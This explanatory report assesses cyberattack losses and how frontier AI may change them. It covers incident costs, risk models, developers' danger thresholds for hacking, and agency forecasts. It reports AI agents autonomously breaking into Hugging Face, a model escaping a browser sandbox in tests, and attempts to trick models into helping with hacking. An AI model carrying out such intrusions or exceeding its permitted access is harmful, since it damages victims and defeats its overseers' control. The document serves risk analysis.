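Before 2026, attackers caused billions of dollars in damage without frontier models. The table gives estimates for some of the most expensive cases and for the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident.

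| Event | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | About $4 billion | A risk-modelling company's estimate of worldwide losses |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Over $10 billion | A US government estimate of worldwide damage |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | About $3.1 billion | Costs that its owner, UnitedHealth, reported for 2024 |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion | A model of direct losses at the largest US companies, except Microsoft |
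| Jaguar Land Rover, from August 2025 | £1.9 billion | A model of losses at the carmaker, its suppliers and dealers |

These figures measure different things, so they don't provide a precise ranking of the events. UnitedHealth counted its own costs but not those of the hospitals and pharmacies that couldn't get paid. The CrowdStrike estimate excludes small companies and most of the world outside the United States. Six large companies, including the drugmaker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, reported combined losses of about $2.3 billion from NotPetya, but the rest of the $10 billion is much harder to check.

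The Jaguar Land Rover figure comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies large cyber events. It estimated the carmaker's losses during a factory shutdown of about five weeks, then added losses at more than 5,000 other organisations. The total ranged from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, depending on how quickly production recovered.

In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Other companies froze about $2.5 billion of it, leaving a net loss of $3.8 billion, according to *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026). Roberts blames North Korea and thinks the speed of the theft suggests that the hackers used AI, but reports no evidence that AI agents carried it out. Speed is weak evidence, because an ordinary program can also empty accounts quickly.

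Binance described a campaign that began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install an AI coding tool. The hackers also used fake job interviews and compromised the company's internal AI tools, according to Greig (2026) in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. North Korea denied responsibility.

### Worms and shared suppliers

Separate break-ins add up slowly because the attacker has to get into each victim's systems individually. A worm copies itself, so one release can reach victims its makers have never heard of. If the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, one machine becomes a million in about three hours and twenty minutes. The WannaCry worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier and reached more than 200,000 computers.

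One failure at a shared supplier can stop thousands of customers. Attackers broke into Change Healthcare, which handled payments for much of the US health system, by using a stolen password on a system that lacked multi-factor authentication. The security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update. The attackers behind NotPetya hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it then spread through the networks of companies that installed the update.

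Suppose 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. On average ten will have one, and in most years the number will be between four and 16. Suppose instead that the only risk is a shared supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of a failure that stops all 1,000 companies. The average is still ten companies a year, but in about 99 years out of 100 none are affected, and in the remaining year all of them are.

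Shutdowns usually cost more in total when they hit all the companies at once than when they hit them separately, even if the average number of victims is the same. A company that stops alone can often hire specialists for repairs, and its customers can often buy from a competitor. If all the companies stop together, there may be no competitor still working and too few specialists to go around. Suppliers that could have survived losing one customer may go bankrupt.

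AI agents could make separate break-ins more like a worm attack. Someone could run 1,000 agents against 1,000 companies at once, with each agent looking for a different way in. But each attack would still cost money and could fail independently of the others, so the damage would probably spread more slowly than a worm's.

### Why recovery limits the losses

Losses from these events stopped growing because people got the systems working again. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. It needed a copy of the data that controlled access to its network, and found an intact one on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the attack. A security researcher slowed WannaCry within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. Binance reopened withdrawals for the main currencies within about two days.

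Some of this was luck. Recovery would be harder if attackers destroyed backups or damaged many organisations at once, and slower if they broke equipment. A company can reinstall software in days, but a new high-voltage transformer can take more than a year to arrive. Recovery time matters about as much as the number of victims, because a factory that loses £50 million a day loses £500 million in ten days and £5 billion in a hundred.

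### Scenarios and risk models

No past event gives a reliable upper limit on the damage, so insurers also study hypothetical ones. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which hackers attack a major financial payments system and disrupt business around the world. They estimated that the attack would reduce global economic output over five years by $2.2 trillion in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

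That average is about 350 times the estimate for NotPetya, but the two aren't directly comparable because the scenario includes knock-on effects throughout the economy. The researchers assumed that the attack succeeded and calculated what would follow, so the average is not a forecast or evidence that anyone, with or without AI, could carry out the attack. It also depends heavily on how long they assumed the disruption would last.

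Other models estimate how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. In December 2025, researchers led by the French non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each model estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of getting through each stage of the attack, and the harm if they succeed. The researchers asked experts, and language models playing the part of experts, how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on hacking tests. They then ran many simulations with values drawn from the estimates to produce a range of outcomes. In these models, AI raised attackers' success, speed and reach.

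This method makes the assumptions visible, so other people can replace the ones they disagree with. But no good data links test scores to the success of real criminals, so the results depend on judgement. Errors also multiply, so if each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16. In 2025, models were already close to the maximum score on Cybench, one of the tests the researchers used.

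### A worked example

The simplest version of such a model has three factors:

yearly loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose criminals make 100,000 serious attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 successes and a yearly loss of $500 million. The table varies these invented figures to show what effect AI might have.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
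|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $500 million |
| Agents make attempts cheaper | 1,000,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $5 billion |
| Better models succeed more often | 100,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Victims recover faster | 100,000 | 1% | $250,000 | $250 million |
| More attempts, but on small companies | 1,000,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 million |
| More attempts, but better defences | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 | $500 million |

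Ten times as many attempts can therefore mean ten times the loss or no change at all, so a rise in attempts is not enough to tell which row of the table applies. The factors also affect each other. Cheap agents make it worth attacking small companies, which have less to lose, and a large increase in attempts may push defenders to install fixes sooner.

If a rare disaster as costly as NotPetya has a one-in-twenty chance of happening in any year, it adds an average of $500 million a year, as much as all the ordinary attacks at the starting point. If an event on the scale of the Lloyd's scenario has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it adds $3.5 billion and makes up seven-eighths of the total. At one in a hundred, it adds $35 billion.

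Nobody knows which of those last two chances is closer to the truth, and a few years without the event would not settle it. Even if the chance is one in a hundred each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years would pass without the event. An analyst who looked only at ordinary attacks could therefore measure all three factors accurately and still miss most of the expected loss. The Binance theft is a real example on a smaller scale. If every organisation that gangs claimed to have attacked in the third quarter of 2026 had paid the average demand of $602,400, the gangs would have collected about $1.6 billion, less than half of Binance's net loss.

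### Deaths and other harms that money does not measure

When ransomware disables a hospital's computers, staff may have to turn ambulances away, postpone operations and wait longer for test results. It is hard to prove that such a delay killed a particular patient, because the patient was already ill. In 2020 a woman died after an attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, forced her ambulance to go to another city. Prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused her death. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, the trust that runs King's College Hospital found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death.

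Statistical comparisons can reveal deaths from ransomware that can't be identified by examining single cases. Researchers at the University of Minnesota studied patients who were already in US hospitals when ransomware struck, and compared their death rates with those at other times and in hospitals that had not been attacked. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out younger patients and people who never reached the hospital.

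Stolen medical records are another harm that is hard to value in dollars. The Change Healthcare attackers took data on about 190 million people, who can't replace their medical history as they could a bank card. Loss estimates also tend to leave out what spies learn and what happens to dissidents whose phones a government has hacked.

There is less evidence on the harm from power failures. The best-known cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid cut off electricity for hours, and nobody has published a reliable count of deaths from them. Longer failures with other causes give some idea of the danger. Texas officially attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 winter storm, which left millions of people without power for days, though the cold and icy roads would have caused some of those deaths even if the power had stayed on.

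## Judgements by developers, security agencies and forecasters

Loss figures arrive late and rarely show whether the attackers used AI. Judgements by developers and intelligence agencies are also evidence, because developers can test a model before anyone outside the company has seen it and agencies can read secret intelligence about hostile states. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which assesses the threat up to 2028, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources.

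These judgements can give useful warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the unreleased Astra model might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so defenders had almost four weeks' notice of an ability they could not test themselves.

Those who issue warnings may gain from them, since agencies need budgets and developers sell security products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, advertises a model for finding and fixing flaws, two months after the company gave Astra that highest rating. But developers also have reason to play down danger, because a high rating means paying for more safeguards and perhaps delaying a release.

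### How developers define dangerous hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The table compares these levels with the 2025 policies of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do |
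|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
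| Anthropic | No formal threshold, but a commitment to investigate whether models can enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |

OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do, so a tester can check them fairly directly. Google DeepMind defines its level by expected harm, which also depends on who gets the model and how well defenders respond. Its first policy, from 2024, was more concrete, with one level covering models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The agents that attackers used in autumn 2026 came close to doing this. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview without having a formal threshold, so a company's written policy is an incomplete guide to how it will act.

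Neither of OpenAI's Critical criteria requires the model to avoid detection, the skill on which models have made the least progress in tests. A model can therefore qualify as Critical even if a good security team would notice its attacks fairly easily.

### The Critical rating

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. The announcement described the threshold in less strict terms than the framework does. The framework requires exploits for "hardened real-world critical systems" made "without human intervention", whereas the announcement described exploits for "well-protected systems" made without a person guiding each step.

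The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI determined that both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, met the Critical threshold.

AISI said its results on Zero Energy supported the rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but it did not test GPT-6.2 Sol. Thesis9 reports that AISI was referring specifically to the second criterion, a new attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. Whether the test meets that criterion depends on what counts as hardened, because Zero Energy had strong automatic protections but also a configuration mistake and nobody monitoring it.

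The evidence for the first criterion is more mixed. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model escaped a browser's sandbox and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. But Irregular tested the same model on real products and concluded that it could not yet break into fully hardened targets.

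Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified sufficient safeguards. In August it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and it released the model two days after confirming the rating. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some rewriting was unavoidable because the 2025 version did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether its own model had crossed it and decided what to do next.

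In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI monitors its users, so a real attacker might lose their account before the tenth attempt.

### What security agencies expect

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. Martin noted in September that it was still unclear what this transformation would be. The warning is almost impossible to prove wrong because the alliance did not specify the change and said only that it "could" happen.

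The NCSC's forecasts are easier to check because British intelligence analysts share a scale on which "highly likely" means a probability of about 80–90% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports three judgements from the review of 3 November. The NCSC thinks it almost certain that AI will act as a "force multiplier". It thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI hacking to pursue their goals by 2028, and highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by then.

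The infrastructure forecast could come true without much damage. Ransomware with some AI-written code that disrupted one small water company for an afternoon would probably count. Attackers can also threaten infrastructure without AI. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off 500,000 people if it had worked. The published accounts don't attribute it to AI.

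News coverage made the forecast sound more certain. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) softens the headline's "will" to "will likely" in its first sentence. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, describes Britain as "facing" such attacks within two years. In the speech, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, put much of the blame on organisations that had "got away with tech on the cheap" and left old weaknesses for AI to find.

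On 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC asked organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies reports that the agency considered any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards. It did not give the proportion, and the average company should be much more worried if it is 50% than if it is 2%. The NCSC also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and it expected such attacks to be detectable.

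OpenAI's rating, AISI's support for it and the NCSC's December warning are not independent judgements. AISI tested OpenAI's models, and the NCSC was responding to AISI's test, which used a network whose design the NCSC had helped to review. If Zero Energy was much easier to attack than a real company's network, AISI's support and the NCSC's warning would both be less convincing.

In 2025 the security company Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals and reported that 78% of chief information security officers agreed AI-powered threats were having a significant impact on their organisations. Respondents gave their impressions, so the survey is better evidence of how worried security staff were than of how many AI-assisted attacks they faced. Darktrace also sells AI-based defences, which gives it a commercial interest in the result.

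### How earlier forecasts turned out

Steinhardt predicted in 2023 that models would probably be superhuman at hacking by 2030. By late 2026 models were ahead of the typical professional on several measures, so progress is at least on schedule. Epoch AI mentions a browser exploit written by Claude Mythos that was more reliable than the best previous human attempts. But that is one exploit, and nobody has yet run a fair contest between the latest models and the best human hackers, so it is too early to call the forecast correct if "superhuman" means better than the best humans.

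The scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was more specific. In it, the leading AI of February 2027 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 already looked somewhat like this, with hundreds of agents sharing discoveries and exploiting new flaws, although the defenders did remove the agents. The forecast seems to have been about right on ability, and its date was perhaps slightly late.

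In May 2025 the NCSC published an assessment of the period to 2027. It expected AI tools to spread to many more attackers, as has happened with Artex and similar frameworks. It also thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction more than five months before 2027. The NCSC's judgement could still have been reasonable, because "unlikely" on its scale means a 25–35% chance, and events with that probability should happen fairly often. The forecast was more accurate for deliberate attacks. In the attack on Taiwan's government in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, people still seem to have chosen the targets and done some of the hacking.

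GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December, OpenAI was therefore planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk, meaning it could write remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Less than nine months later, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time.

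AISI has also underestimated progress. Between November 2025 and February 2026 it raised its estimate of how fast models were improving, and the next models still beat the new trend. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no sign of a slowdown. An unbiased forecaster should revise down about as often as up, so after repeated upward revisions the latest forecast may well be too low too.

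Forecasts of harm have a weaker record. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would make cyber threats more frequent and more intense. The agency counted 204 nationally significant incidents in Britain in the year to August 2025 and 80 in the year to August 2026. Unless it changed how it classifies incidents, the number of serious attacks fell by more than half while models improved greatly. One country's count can fall for many reasons, and ransomware gangs claimed a record number of victims worldwide soon afterwards. Still, the fall is a good reason not to assume that damage will increase because models become more capable.

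### The sceptics' case

Some critics think the warnings mainly serve the companies that issue them. When Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He argued that companies were using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. Others, like the Cornell computer scientist Thickstun, suspect the aim is to impress investors.

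The strongest version of this argument is that, without lying, a company can choose which results to publish, test its model under favourable conditions, describe the outcome dramatically and then sell the remedy. LeCun had interests too, since Meta was then a leading publisher of open-weight models.

Later evidence has weakened the argument about ability. Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous agents before it knew whose they were, and security companies in Taiwan and Israel found state hackers using models not made by OpenAI or Anthropic. Martin reports that China's top intelligence official has expressed similar concerns about AI and hacking, even though Beijing does not want to help American companies raise money. Regulation has not always helped the companies, since the US order of June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two of its models.

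The suspicion is still useful for claims that only the seller has tested, such as Booz Allen's 95% figure for its own counter-AI methods, and for the details of Anthropic's espionage report, which outsiders still can't verify.

The other objection is that most victims are breached through known weaknesses, so a model that finds new ones changes little. Garrity's conclusion that AI has had only a modest effect on exploitation supports this. The NCSC largely agrees about how attackers get in, reporting in its annual review that most successful attacks used known flaws, stolen credentials or deception. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or the exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services.

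The 88% figure supports the objection less than it seems to, because it measures how attackers got in, not whether the flaw they used was new. An attacker who used a zero-day against a company's website would count as exploiting a public-facing application. The finding that most attacks used familiar methods is better support. The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 followed the same pattern, though exploited zero-days also became more common that year.

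But cheap agents exploit familiar weaknesses best. The NCSC forecasts that AI will mostly scale up existing techniques rather than find new flaws, so the sceptics' evidence does not contradict its forecast. The two sides disagree about how much damage a large increase in ordinary attacks would do. The latest annual count can't be used to settle this, because it ends on 31 August 2026, three days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and just before the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks begin to rise.
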